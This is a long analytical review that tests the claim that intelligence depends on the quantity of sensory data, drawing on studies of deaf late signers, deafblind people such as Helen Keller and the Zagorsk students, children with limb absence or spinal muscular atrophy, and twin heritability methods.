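Missing early language appears to harm grammar more. In *Early Language Acquisition and Adult Language Ability* (2010), the linguist Rachel Mayberry reviews her comparisons of deaf people who began to learn a language at different ages. One comparison was between two groups who had started learning American Sign Language late in childhood. One group had been born deaf and had little language before that. The other had grown up hearing and speaking English, then lost their hearing and learned to sign as a second language. As adults, the people who already had a first language were much better at understanding and repeating signed sentences.

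Both groups had started signing at a similar age, so age alone can't explain the difference. Having heard speech in childhood might explain it, if hearing prepares the brain for language. Mayberry and her co-workers tested this in a 2002 study in *Nature*. Deaf adults who had signed from an early age did about as well on English grammar as hearing adults who had learned English as a second language. Deaf adults without early language did much worse. Early sign language had therefore prepared people for English even though they had never heard it.

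Two 2023 studies in the Mayberry Lab's *Publications* list report that restricted early language impairs the learning of complex sentences and affects the structure of language regions in the adult brain. These effects on language don't show that late learners have low fluid intelligence. Researchers also can't randomly assign deaf people to early or late language, and families who find a signing school for a two-year-old may help their child in other ways.

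### The same bytes with and without language

A deaf child whose parents sign receives almost the same amount of sensory data as one whose parents don't, because the optic nerve delivers roughly as many bits whether or not the person in view is signing. If intelligence depended on the amount of data, the two children should develop equally well. Evidence from grammar, and more tentatively from numbers and beliefs, suggests that they don't.

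Deafness removes far more data than missing the words a person would normally take in during childhood, which would fit in less than a gigabyte as text. Yet deaf people average close to 100 on performance (nonverbal) IQ tests.

That near-normal average is weaker evidence against the sensory-data argument than Patel implies, because the quantity claim also predicts that deafness will do little harm. But the claim doesn't predict the harm from missing language. A defender could plausibly answer that language is worth far more per byte than sight, but the argument depends on bytes of sight and text being worth about the same.

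The effect of timing is also hard to explain with any theory based on the total amount of data a person receives. A deaf person who learns to sign at twelve may, after forty years, have received far more sign language than a signing six-year-old and still have trouble with sentences that the child understands.

### Do signers take in less language?

Patel's remark on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that signers take in far less than 200 million tokens of language is probably wrong, or at least exaggerated, for people who have signed from birth. Sign languages have their own grammar and can express anything that speech can. Counting signs understates the input because one sign can include information that English spreads over several words. Signers produce fewer signs a minute than speakers produce words, but they convey ideas at a similar rate.

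Deaf children miss some language that hearing children pick up without trying, such as conversations behind their backs or in the next room. If this and the slower rate of signing together halved Patel's figure to 100 million tokens, a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the low end of his range, would still have received 100,000 times as much. His larger point about how little language people need still holds, but it hardly depends on signers, since the gap is nearly as large for hearing people.

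Patel's description fits deaf children who can't make out speech and whose families don't sign. These children receive far less language, and his claim of full general intelligence is least certain for them. Many catch up in some respects, and the Nicaraguan homesigners managed work and daily life with almost no conventional language. But those homesigners could not reliably match the number of objects in a set of more than three, which most hearing children learn to do in their first years at school.

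## People who are both deaf and blind

Steven Byrnes writes that deafblind people are about as intelligent and capable as everyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing senses. By his figures, a child without sight or hearing receives about half a per cent of the usual sensory data, so normal intelligence in such children would be very strong evidence against the idea that intelligence depends on the amount of data received. A few deafblind people have reached a high intellectual level, but nearly all the famous ones could see and hear in early childhood. Among children deafblind from birth, intelligence ranges from normal to profoundly impaired, and whatever damaged their eyes and ears has often affected the brain too.

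### Degrees of deafblindness

The Nordic countries define deafblindness as a loss of sight and hearing so severe that neither sense can make up for the other. A deaf person can read lips and a blind person can follow a conversation by ear, but a deafblind person may be able to do neither. According to an explainer from McGill University, most deafblind people are older adults whose sight and hearing have declined with age. They developed their intelligence with both senses, so they can't help test the argument.

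Few deafblind people lack both senses completely. *Cognitive potential of children and adolescents with CHARGE syndrome and deafblindness* (Skei, Skei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person with tunnel vision who can still recognise parts of a social situation. Others hear part of the range of sound.

The age at which a person loses sight and hearing matters as much as the degree of loss. *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities* counts deafblindness as congenital if it is present at birth or appears in the first year, and is severe enough to stop language from developing. People with acquired deafblindness learned a language first. Byrnes doesn't say whether he means people with congenital or acquired deafblindness.

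### Laura Bridgman and Helen Keller

Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, lost her sight and hearing to scarlet fever at two, after she had begun to talk. The fever also took most of her sense of smell and taste. At seven she entered the Perkins school for the blind in Boston, where its director, Samuel Howe, stuck labels with raised letters on everyday objects such as spoons and keys. She learned to match the labels to the objects, then to build the words from separate letters, and finally to spell with her fingers. No intelligence test existed in her lifetime, but she went on to study arithmetic and geography, kept a journal and helped to teach sewing at the school.

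Helen Keller, born in Alabama in 1880, became deafblind after an illness at 19 months. She recalled in her autobiography that she kept one spoken word, "wah-wah" for water, and invented signs, such as pretending to slice and butter bread when she wanted some. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived in March 1887, when Keller was six. Sullivan spelled the name of each object into Keller's hand while she touched it, then moved on to actions and whole sentences. By July, Keller could write a letter to a cousin without help. Three years later she learned to speak by feeling the positions of a teacher's lips and tongue and copying them. She became the first deafblind person to graduate from university and wrote many books.

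When Keller mimed buttering bread, she already had something in mind and expected another person to understand it. Her invented signs therefore don't fit well with the old picture of the deafblind child as a mind imprisoned for lack of language. Bakhurst and Padden (1991), in *The Meshcheryakov Experiment*, identify this picture as the source of the popular idea that Keller's mind woke up when she grasped the meaning of the word "water" at a pump.

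If the eyes deliver 12 million bits a second, Keller had received about 34 terabytes of visual data before her illness at 19 months. That is more than the 20 terabytes of compressed text in one of the largest text corpora, and a defender of the sensory-data argument could cite it. But it is only about a ninth of what a sighted 12-year-old has received, and her university classmates had received even more. If intelligence kept rising with the total amount of data, she should have been far behind them.

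### The four students from Zagorsk

In 1963, a school for deafblind children opened in Zagorsk, near Moscow. The psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov did his main work there. He thought these children's greatest problem was being cut off from other people and that missing sensory information mattered less, so he began with everyday activities that a child and an adult could do together.

One of his pupils, Nina, was at least four years old and took no active part in being fed. Her teacher put a spoonful of food in her mouth but waited for her to take the food with her upper lip. She ate more actively only after weeks or months of this training. In later lessons, an adult would guide a child's hands through getting dressed, then start the movement and let the child continue. When the child got stuck, the two had to communicate, and the movements became gestures. Moving both hands from the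 ankles to the waist, for example, came to mean putting on trousers. Teachers then introduced Braille and Russian words spelled into the child's palm.

Meshcheryakov and his predecessors described untaught deafblind children as sitting still for hours without exploring anything by touch. Bakhurst and Padden warn that this evidence is fragmentary and anecdotal, and comes partly from parents. But if it is broadly right, estimates of how much data touch can deliver may greatly overstate what such a child receives, because skin provides little information about objects the child never handles.

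Four pupils from the school graduated in psychology from Moscow State University in 1977, and all four went into research. Alexander Suvorov became a professor and wrote more than 270 publications, according to *Zagorsk Experiment and the Fate of the Scientist* (Sorokin, Darinskaia and colleagues, 2024). Sergei Sirotkin earned a doctorate in philosophy and led work on the rehabilitation of deafblind people.

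The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, a friend of Meshcheryakov, presented the four as proof that upbringing creates the human mind. In a 1977 article in the Communist Party journal *Kommunist*, he wrote that education had succeeded despite a complete lack of sight and hearing, and that such children start with no mind at all. The case histories in Meshcheryakov's *Awakening to Life* (1974) are quite different from Ilyenkov's account.

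| Student | Sight | Hearing | Speech | First schooling or lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergei Sirotkin | Poor from birth, blind at 5 | Poor from birth | None before teaching | Age 6 |
| Yuri Lerner | Normal until 4, then very little | Declined from 4, deaf at 7 | Normal until 4 | Age 9 |
| Natasha Korneyeva | Normal until 2½, then very poor | Poor from 2½, deaf at 11 | Talking by 2½ | Age 9 |
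| Alexander Suvorov | Declined from 3, only light by 5 | Declined from 9 | Well developed by 7 | Age 7 |

Lerner was 17 when he came to Zagorsk and had already finished primary education through individual lessons. Suvorov had spent several years at a school for the blind, where he could at first hear his teachers.

### The dispute over falsification

In *Феномен слепоглухоты* ("The Phenomenon of Deafblindness", 2018), the philosopher David Dubrovsky accuses Ilyenkov and his supporters of falsifying the results. Dubrovsky, who had argued with Ilyenkov about the role of genes since the 1960s, writes that all four students lost their sight and hearing fairly late, after they had learned to speak. He adds that two still had some sight and the other two some hearing, and that Suvorov could travel around Moscow alone by public transport.

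Meshcheryakov's records support most of this. Lerner and Korneyeva each had about 2 per cent of normal visual acuity. Sirotkin and Suvorov had hearing losses of between 50 and 80 decibels. Another pupil with similar losses could make out speech if it was loud, although Suvorov no longer could by the time he reached Zagorsk. But if the records are accurate, Dubrovsky is wrong about Sirotkin, who had impaired sight and hearing from birth and had not learned to speak. Sirotkin is therefore the most informative of the four, though even he had some sight until he was five.

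Meshcheryakov published these details himself, so the charge of falsification doesn't fit him. Bakhurst and Padden also defend Ilyenkov. They argue that a Soviet journal in the 1970s would have printed an article on this subject only if it celebrated Soviet science, and that he was trying to win support for the school. These reasons may excuse Ilyenkov, but they don't make his account reliable.

Bakhurst and Padden point out that success in teaching children who were totally deafblind from birth would not prove that upbringing alone creates the mind, although both sides in the dispute assumed it would. Someone who thinks the mind's abilities are innate could say that a lack of sensory input had suppressed them and that teaching released them. Such a success would still count heavily against the claim that intelligence depends on the quantity of sensory data, but it would leave open how much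 the child's priors had contributed.

### The other pupils

Julia V., a less famous pupil, is in one respect a better test than the four graduates, because she was totally blind and Meshcheryakov's staff found no trace of hearing. She developed normally until she had meningitis at two and a half, and she lost her speech soon afterwards. When Julia was three, her mother began to teach her signs, with specialist advice. At fourteen she joined a group of deafblind pupils at the Moscow institute where Meshcheryakov ran a laboratory. There she learned Braille, acquired a wide vocabulary and used fairly complex grammar correctly in her writing, though her conversation lagged behind. Later, at the Zagorsk school, she was working towards completing eight years of ordinary schooling.

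Most of the pupils Meshcheryakov describes progressed much more slowly. Anatoly T., deafblind from birth, had been at the school since it opened and had completed only the first year of its special syllabus. He also had severe diabetes and signs of a brain disorder. Tata P., whose brain had been injured before birth, learned to repeat signs and words over four years but could rarely connect words with what they stood for. After five years of teaching, Inna A. could answer simple questions, but only with memorised answers.

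All these children had teachers trained in the same methods, so the teaching alone can't explain why four pupils reached university. The amount of sight and hearing the children had left can't explain it either, since Tata had about 3 to 4 per cent of normal visual acuity, more than any of the four had when they arrived. Brain damage probably explains much of the difference, along with the years of normal development that most of the graduates had behind them.

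### Children born deafblind

CHARGE syndrome is the leading cause of congenital deafblindness, according to *Anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) in adults with CHARGE syndrome*. This rare genetic condition usually results from a mutation in the gene CHD7, which helps control the activity of other genes in the embryo. The mutation can disrupt the development of the eyes, ears, heart and brain. Between 50 and 70 per cent of people with the syndrome are deafblind.

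Blake and Prasad (2006), in *CHARGE syndrome*, report that intelligence ranges from normal to profoundly impaired. *Epigenetics of cognition and behavior* cites a study of seven people whose IQs ranged from 54 to 92, and a study of 50 people in which nearly half scored below 70. About 2 per cent of the general population scores that low. These figures include people with CHARGE who are not deafblind, so they don't show how deafblindness itself affects intelligence.

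Brain malformations, an unusually small head and poor vision all predict lower intelligence in people with CHARGE. The link with vision fits the sensory-data argument, but it could also arise because more severe cases of the syndrome involve more damage to both the eyes and the brain.

Congenital rubella poses the same problem. The virus passes from a pregnant woman to the fetus and can damage the eyes, the ears and the brain. Vernon's average for deaf children with rubella can't be applied to those who were also blind. The psychiatrist Stella Chess, who studied children born after the 1964 American rubella epidemic, found much more autism and intellectual disability than usual, but her sample wasn't limited to deafblind children either.

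An ordinary intelligence test can also badly underestimate a deafblind child's intelligence. The child may miss part of the instructions, search a page too slowly, or know an answer but have no way to give it. *Cognitive Assessment of Children Who Are Deafblind* advises psychologists to be cautious with standard norms and to record every change they make to a test. But each change also makes the score harder to compare with other people's.

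### A Norwegian test of equal potential

Skei and colleagues tried to find out how much ability ordinary testing misses. They tested 15 children and adolescents with CHARGE syndrome, most of the school-aged children in Norway known to have it. About half were deafblind. A neuropsychologist first gave them seven parts of the WISC-V, the fifth edition of the Wechsler test for children, under the standard rules. When a child had failed enough items to end a part, the neuropsychologist returned to the last three failed items and continued from there with enlarged print, stronger contrast, signing the child could see or feel, and no time limit.

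The average score was 78.5 under the standard rules and 87.5 with the help. Deafblind children scored significantly lower than the others at first, but both groups averaged roughly 84 after the changes. Two deafblind children who had scored at the bottom of the scale obtained measurable scores. Skei and colleagues conclude that people with and without deafblindness have equal cognitive potential.

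The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Scores could only rise in the second round, so children who had failed more items at first had more to gain. The researchers also compared the second-round scores with norms from children who had worked under time limits. Scores on Coding, in which a child copies symbols as fast as possible, were among those that rose most, but without a time limit the task no longer measures speed.

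The study also had only seven children in one group and eight in the other, and scores varied so widely that it was more likely than not to miss a true difference of less than about 25 points. The published averages are slightly inconsistent, since two groups that each average 84 can't have a combined average of 87.5.

Because both groups of children have CHARGE, a difference between them is more likely to come from missing sight and hearing than a difference from healthy children would be. But comparing them only with each other doesn't test Byrnes's claim that deafblind children are as intelligent as the general population. Even with help, these children averaged 12.5 points below the norm.

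### What exceptional lives can prove

Keller and the Zagorsk graduates show that a person can study at university, write books and do research after many years with little or no sight and hearing. Human intelligence therefore doesn't require normal sight and hearing throughout childhood, though some sight or hearing in the first years of life may still be necessary. Sorokin and colleagues say that the outlook is less favourable for children with total deafblindness than for those who lose their sight and hearing after the age of three.

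These lives also do not show what usually happens, because Keller became famous for succeeding and the organisers in Moscow chose four pupils who already did very well at school. Keller attributed part of her success to the advantages of her birth and surroundings, and wrote that the "power to rise is not within the reach of everyone".

These people also received a great deal of teaching. Sullivan taught Keller individually from when Keller was six, and later spelled university lectures into her hand. The words she spelled would take up very little space as text, but Sullivan chose many of them to suit what Keller was doing or trying to understand, and corrected her mistakes. A sighted child receives far more data, but little of it is chosen so carefully. Keller's success is therefore good evidence that well-chosen data can replace a very large quantity of sensory data, but not that input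 doesn't matter.

The slow progress of many children born deafblind is equally hard to interpret, because brain damage, missing senses and late access to language often occur together. A fair test of Byrnes's claim would need children who had almost no sight or hearing from birth, had healthy brains, and learned a language by touch from infancy. None of these group studies examined such children separately.

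## People born without limbs or unable to move

Helen Keller learned her first words while touching the things they named. Some theories of the mind imply that handling objects matters more than sight or hearing. To test these theories, psychologists have studied people who can see and hear but were born without limbs or with muscles too weak to move their limbs. Most of these people have normal intelligence test scores, but many young children with the most severe muscle disease score low, and researchers still dispute why.

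### Thinking that grows out of action

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget believed that infants think by acting. Over roughly their first two years, they grasp, drop and search for things, and so discover that a hidden toy still exists and that one event causes another. He thought later reasoning develops from these actions once the child can perform them mentally. If the actions have to involve hands, a child who cannot handle objects should fall behind, most of all in understanding objects and space.

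Theories of embodied cognition make a similar claim about adults. According to *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2019), their core assumption is that to understand a word such as "write", a person has to reactivate the motor patterns learned by writing.

Both theories concern control over sensory data more than its quantity. A paralysed child receives about as many bits through the eyes as a child who can crawl. But the crawling child can turn a cup over to look underneath, or throw a toy off a high chair again and again, like the infants LeCun describes. The paralysed child has much less control over what they see. Paralysis should therefore do little harm to intelligence if quantity matters, but it could do a great deal if control matters.

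An experiment with six-month-olds suggests that handling an object helps infants recognize it, at least briefly. Moehring and Frick (2013), in *Touching Up Mental Rotation*, let some infants handle an object and let others only watch it. Those who had handled it later looked longer at its mirror image than at the object itself, so they could tell the two apart. Those who had only watched showed no sign of noticing the difference. The experiment does not show that infants who never handle anything are worse at such tasks in the long run.

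### Children born without limbs

Around 1960, many women took the sedative thalidomide during pregnancy, and thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs. This allowed psychologists to study how children develop when they can't use their hands normally. Thérèse Décarie, a Canadian psychologist who had written about Piaget's account of infancy, published studies of these children's mental and emotional development in 1967 and 1968.

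Doctors in Montreal had already examined 41 people born with limb anomalies, to prepare for treating the thalidomide children. *Congenital Anomalies of the Limbs* (1964) reports that they found no relation between intelligence and disability. If thought depended on handling objects, the most disabled patients should have scored lowest. However, a study of 41 people can easily miss a moderate relation, and the finding doesn't show that the group's average intelligence was normal.

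*Cognitive development in the absence of object manipulation during infancy* (Kopp and Shaperman, 1973) describes the best-known case, a boy born without limbs. Until he received an artificial arm at two and a half, he explored by looking and listening, and by batting and rolling objects with his head and trunk. At about three, he took the Stanford-Binet intelligence test and a test of sensorimotor skills, and the researchers recorded his spontaneous speech. On most measures he was at or near the level expected for his age.

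The artificial arm is unlikely to explain this result, because he got it less than a year before the tests and after the period in which Piaget thought handling objects mattered most. But he had not been passive before he got the arm, since he could roll a ball with his head and see what happened next.

A similar case involves Roberts syndrome, a rare genetic condition that severely shortens all four limbs and often causes intellectual disability. *Roberts/Pseudothalidomide Syndrome and Normal Intelligence* describes a boy who had all the syndrome's physical features but developed normally at school. These two cases show that a child can develop normal intelligence without normal limbs, but they don't show how often this happens.

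### Children who cannot crawl or walk

Spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die, has been the subject of larger studies. Children with type I never sit without support, and most died in infancy before drugs became available. Those with type II can sit but never walk, and those with type III learn to walk. Sensation is normal in every type, according to *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019). These children therefore keep nearly all their sensory data but lose much of their control over it.

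In 2002, von Gontard and colleagues published the largest study of intelligence in young people with spinal muscular atrophy, covering 96 children and adolescents aged 6 to 18. They averaged 109.6 on Raven's matrices, a test of fluid reasoning, and 103.8 on a broader battery. Outdated norms can inflate such averages, so it is more reliable to compare them with other children tested at the same time. The researchers also tested 45 healthy siblings and 59 unrelated healthy children. The adolescents with the disease had higher verbal IQs than the healthy adolescents, perhaps because young people who can't play sport put more effort into learning.

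Children with the three types did not differ in intelligence, although those with type I had never been able to sit alone and those with type III had walked. This is strong evidence against the idea that children need to move around to learn to reason. But 128 of the researchers' original 261 patients had died, most of them with type I, and some of the 18 survivors classed as type I were close to type II. The study therefore provides little evidence about the most severely paralysed children.

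Toddlers with type II also do well on tasks about objects and space, where Piaget's theory predicts the most trouble. Rivière and Lécuyer tested 12 of them, aged about two. An experimenter hid a toy in one of three cups on a table and turned the tabletop 180 degrees, and the child had to find it. The toddlers did as well as healthy children. In a harder hiding task, another group with type II did better than healthy children. Polido and colleagues mention two possible reasons: healthy toddlers tend to grab impulsively, and weak muscles may have slowed the others enough to help them choose correctly. In a third study, children with type II understood spatial words as well as healthy children and were better at using "in front of" and "behind".

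All these toddlers could sit and reach for a cup. The studies show that children don't need to crawl or walk to understand space, but leave open whether they could understand it without using their hands.

Adults with the disease have less impressive scores. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies, includes one in which 15 adults with type II averaged 90.7 on perceptual reasoning and 90.3 on working memory. Weak hands might lower the first score, because one of its tasks is a timed test of arranging blocks, but they can't explain the second, which comes from spoken questions. However, *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function* reports that among 31 adults with types II and III, those with worse physical function were better at planning and controlling their attention, which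 is the opposite of what one would expect if a lack of movement harmed thinking.

### Low scores in the severest type

In 2016, American regulators approved the first drug for the disease, and many children with type I now survive. Psychologists can now test children who would previously have died, and many score low. The table uses figures collected by Gnazzo and colleagues to compare studies from before and after the drugs became available.

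| Group | Number | Treated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types I to III, aged 6 to 18 | 96 | None | Mean of 109.6 on Raven's matrices |
| Type I, aged 3 to 11 | 22 | None | Median of 120 on Raven's matrices |
| Types II and III, aged about 9 | 57 | 95% | 3% with intellectual disability, all mild |
| Type I, aged 2 to 5 | 20 | All | 55% below 85 |
| Type I or treated before symptoms, aged about 6 | 31 | All | 29% with intellectual disability |

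The groups in the table differ in more than treatment, so the results do not show that the drugs harm intelligence. The 22 untreated children had survived without the drugs, and more than half had the mildest form of type I. The tests also differ. Raven's matrices only require a child to choose an answer, while the developmental scales used with toddlers often require a child to pick things up.

Even so, a median of 120 is remarkable for children who had never sat alone and whose speech was often badly impaired. Their understanding of grammar was generally normal. By contrast, *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a girl of four and a boy of six who both scored 40 or below, at the bottom of the scale. Neither could count, and the boy did not recognise familiar objects. Treatment with the drug nusinersen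 did not improve their scores.

Gnazzo and colleagues give three possible explanations for the low scores. The first is that the disease affects the brain directly. The protein these children lack is active throughout the body, and mice without enough of it produce fewer new nerve cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Both children Yang and colleagues described had enlarged fluid-filled spaces in the brain, and the boy's white matter looked abnormal.

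Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy usually learn to walk and lose the ability later in childhood, so they have more early experience of movement than children with type II spinal muscular atrophy. Yet in a French study of 12- to 16-year-olds, the Duchenne group had below-normal IQs and the group with spinal muscular atrophy had normal ones. The gene at fault in Duchenne is also active in the brain, which probably explains the difference better than movement does.

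The second explanation is that the tests underestimate children who can barely move or speak. In 2017, Polido and colleagues avoided this problem by having 12 children with type I answer by looking at a picture for two seconds. The children matched identical figures as well as healthy children did, but were slower and less accurate at matching capital letters to small ones, or numerals to written numbers. Letters and numerals have to be taught, so these results may reflect missed lessons as much as weak reasoning. Some may also have been unused to the eye-tracking equipment.

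The third explanation is that these children have fewer chances to explore, play with others and go to school. This explanation is closest to Piaget's view, but it includes much more than handling objects. Yang and colleagues suggest that a lack of conversation and schooling contributed to the low scores of the two children they describe.

Early treatment is associated with better cognitive scores. In *Longitudinal developmental profile of newborns and toddlers treated for spinal muscular atrophy*, six of seven children treated before symptoms appeared had average cognitive scores, and the seventh was in the low average range. Four of the 11 children treated later scored in the low average or abnormal range. Early treatment could protect the brain, but it also lets a child move, explore and complete the tests, so this comparison can't show why the scores were better.

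### Hands or a shared cause?

Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the embodied view in *Beyond Gross Motor Function*. They tested 32 treated children with type I, aged 18 to 30 months. Children with better hand skills scored higher on cognition (a correlation of 0.65) and language (0.75). Overall muscle function, measured with a scale designed for this disease, was not significantly related to cognition. Hand skills still predicted both cognition and language after the researchers adjusted for overall muscle function.

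This fits the idea that handling objects helps children learn to think and that moving around matters less. But toddlers need their hands for many cognitive test items, which would produce a correlation even if handling objects had no effect on thinking. The even stronger link with language is harder to explain that way. It might arise if brain damage impairs hand use, language and reasoning together.

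*Preterm Infants' Manipulative Exploration of Objects* reports that high-risk premature infants turned objects over and passed them from hand to hand less than other infants did. Handling objects at nine months was related to later cognitive ability, but early brain injury could have reduced both.

Researchers can test this by giving children more control and seeing whether their thinking improves. The review by Gnazzo and colleagues includes a study in which 32 toddlers with type I were taught to use powered mobility devices. Their social and cognitive functioning improved noticeably after 8 to 16 weeks. However, the review mentions no comparison with untrained toddlers, and toddlers learn a good deal in four months without training.

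### Recognising actions one has never performed

Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza have tested adults born without arms or hands to examine the embodied claim that people recognise an action by silently imitating it. If the claim is right, these adults should find it hard to recognise that someone is playing a guitar.

*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) compared eight adults born without typical arms with 27 people who had typical limbs. An actress mimed 20 actions, and participants watched longer and longer clips of each action until they recognised it. The adults without typical arms needed about as many clips as the others.

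The result changed when the researchers reduced an actor to 12 moving dots of light. The seven adults who had usable legs typically recognised 10 of the 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the other participants, but did equally well on leg actions. The eighth, who also had no legs, did worse on both. The group recognised nearly all the same arm actions in ordinary video, so their difficulty was with the dot displays.

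Vannuscorps and Caramazza first tested five of these people and concluded that vision alone was enough, even with such sparse images. After testing the larger group, they changed their minds and now think silent imitation helps when an action is hard to make out. This is compatible with a weaker embodied theory. *Reflections on Gregory Hickok's The myth of mirror neurons* argues for one in which the brain's motor system contributes to understanding actions but is not the basis of that understanding.

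In their 2019 study of word meaning, two people with severely shortened arms judged whether verbs referred to concrete or abstract actions. Some of the concrete verbs named actions the participants had performed, such as writing, and others named actions they had never performed, such as shovelling. Having performed an action gave them no detectable advantage. With only two participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

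Studies using pictures of hands have produced conflicting results. In *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, a man born without arms judged whether pictured hands were left or right as quickly and accurately as other people. His answers also depended on how awkward each position would be for a real arm. But Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born without one hand made more errors on such pictures than two-handed people or amputees.

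None of these experiments tested general intelligence. Seven of the eight adults in the 2023 study had two to five years of higher education, which makes a serious intellectual deficit unlikely. But volunteers for psychology experiments may be better educated than most people born without arms.

### Painting with the feet and living without touch

People born without hands often use their feet instead, and their brains adapt. Tom Yendell and Peter Longstaff, two British artists whose mothers took thalidomide, were born without arms and paint with their feet. *Organized Toe Maps in Extreme Foot Users* reports brain scans of both men taken while their toes were touched one at a time. According to PBS's *Intricate 'toe maps' exist in the brains of artists*, each toe had its own brain region, and the regions were arranged in order, as those for fingers normally are. Nine people with typical limbs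 had no such map.

The study was about touch and did not assess the artists' intelligence. But it suggests that people without arms can still handle objects skilfully by using their feet.

An American woman called Kim can move her limbs but was born without the nerve fibres for touch and for sensing the position of her body. If touch carries as much data as sight, as LeCun believes, she has missed over a third of the usual sensory data. UChicago Medicine's *Evidence shows how the human brain may tap into visual cues* describes experiments comparing her with Ian, a British man who lost these senses below the neck at 19.

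When a visual target appeared near the hand, Kim responded much as people with normal touch do, but Ian did not. The researchers think Kim has built up an unconscious sense of her body from vision, whereas Ian has to think about where his limbs are. These experiments tested how people represent their bodies, and UChicago Medicine mentions no intelligence test, so Kim's case can't show whether losing that much sensory data affects intelligence. It does show that another sense can partly substitute for touch.

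### How much action is enough?

A defender of embodied cognition can reply that all these people still act on the world. The boy without limbs rolled objects with his head, the artists have skilled feet, and toddlers with type II can reach for a cup. Even a child who can move little besides the eyes chooses what to look at, and staring at a toy may get an adult to fetch it.

The reply is reasonable, and Piaget counted looking and sucking among an infant's first actions. But accepting it means giving up the claim that children have to handle objects or move around a room. The untreated children with type I are the hardest cases for that claim, because they reasoned well despite having done very little of either. The same problem applies to LeCun's emphasis on interaction if he means physical manipulation, but not if directing one's gaze and getting other people to respond is enough.

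Studies of this kind can't show that intelligence develops without any ability to act, because a child must act in some way to answer a test question. If even the smallest eye movement counts as action, almost any test score is compatible with the claim that intelligence depends on bodily action.

The normal scores aren't evidence against the quantity claim either, because a child with spinal muscular atrophy still receives nearly all the usual sensory data. But control over what they sense could help explain how people learn from less data than the byte counts suggest. Someone who can choose where to look or what to ask for next can skip much of what they already know. Machine-learning researchers sometimes let a program choose its own training examples for the same reason.

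## Twin studies of intelligence

Blindness, deafness and paralysis are too rare to explain much of the spread of intelligence scores in a population. Twin studies bear on the claim that score differences among sighted, hearing and mobile people come from their environments. Most twin researchers attribute half or more of the variation in adults' scores to genetic differences. Estimates made directly from DNA are much lower, and researchers disagree about why.

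### How the method works

Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and have almost exactly the same DNA. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home with the same parents. If identical twins are more alike in IQ than fraternal twins, researchers using this method attribute the extra resemblance to identical twins' greater genetic similarity.

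The calculation divides the variation in IQ into three shares that add up to 1. Heritability (A) is the share that goes with genetic differences. Shared environment (C) covers influences that make children raised together alike, such as their parents' income. Non-shared environment (E) covers whatever makes them differ, including errors in the test. Suppose that identical twins' scores correlate at 0.85 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.60:

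```
identical twins:         A + C  = 0.85
fraternal twins:         ½A + C = 0.60

heritability:            A = 2(0.85 − 0.60) = 0.50
shared environment:      C = 0.85 − 0.50    = 0.35
non-shared environment:  E = 1 − 0.85       = 0.15
```

Real averages are close to these. *The heritability of general cognitive ability increases linearly from childhood* (Haworth, Wright and colleagues, 2010) cites an average correlation of 0.86 from 34 studies of identical twins and 0.60 from 41 studies of fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.52. According to the same paper, the scores of one person tested twice correlate at about 0.90. Measurement error could therefore account for 0.10 of the 0.15 in the example, leaving little for experiences the twins did not share.

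### When the assumptions fail

The best-known assumption is that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar environments. If parents send identical twins to the same clubs because they are identical, the twins' IQs might become more alike for reasons unrelated to genes. If this added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation in the example, the correct heritability would be 2(0.80 − 0.60) = 0.40, and the formula would overestimate it by 0.10.

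*Heritability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that similar treatment alone doesn't violate the assumption. If both twins get more books because their genes make them keep asking for books, the books are part of how genes affect IQ, and the method correctly counts their effect as heritability. Researchers have tested the assumption on twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical. Eric Turkheimer, a behaviour geneticist quoted in the essay, thinks these tests show that the assumption is reasonable, though he recommends some scepticism.

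The formula also assumes that people choose partners without regard to intelligence. In fact, spouses' general intelligence correlates at about 0.40, according to *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities*. Fraternal twins whose parents resemble each other share more than half of the relevant genetic variation, and the formula wrongly credits the extra resemblance to the home. This makes heritability look too low. If people have long chosen partners of similar intelligence to this degree, fraternal twins in the example share about 64 per cent of the relevant variation:

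```
0.85 − 0.60 = (1 − 0.64) × A,   so   A ≈ 0.69   and   C ≈ 0.16
```

Finally, the formula assumes that the effects of different genes add up, but some genes may matter only in combination. Identical twins share every combination, while fraternal twins share about a quarter of two-gene combinations. Suppose that single genes account for 0.40 of the variation, two-gene combinations for 0.20 and shared environment for 0.25. Identical twins would then correlate at 0.85 and fraternal twins at 0.50. The formula would give a heritability of 0.70, although the genetic effects total only 0.60.

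A gene that raises IQ only in certain homes has a similar effect, because the formula counts its influence as purely genetic. *Heritability* cites an argument that such interactions are small, based on an adoption study of how far people went in school.

### Heritability rises with age

To test whether environment matters more as people accumulate experience, Haworth and colleagues combined six twin studies from the United States, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, with about 11,000 pairs in all. The table shows the correlations and the shares they estimated with a more precise version of the formula.

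| Average age | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 17 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The estimated effect of shared environment fell by half. Some of the remaining effect may not come from the home, because people tend to choose partners similar to themselves, which inflates the estimate. Twins are also the same age, so they share more experiences than other siblings do. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* reports that, in early childhood, estimates of shared environment were more than twice as large for twins as for other siblings.

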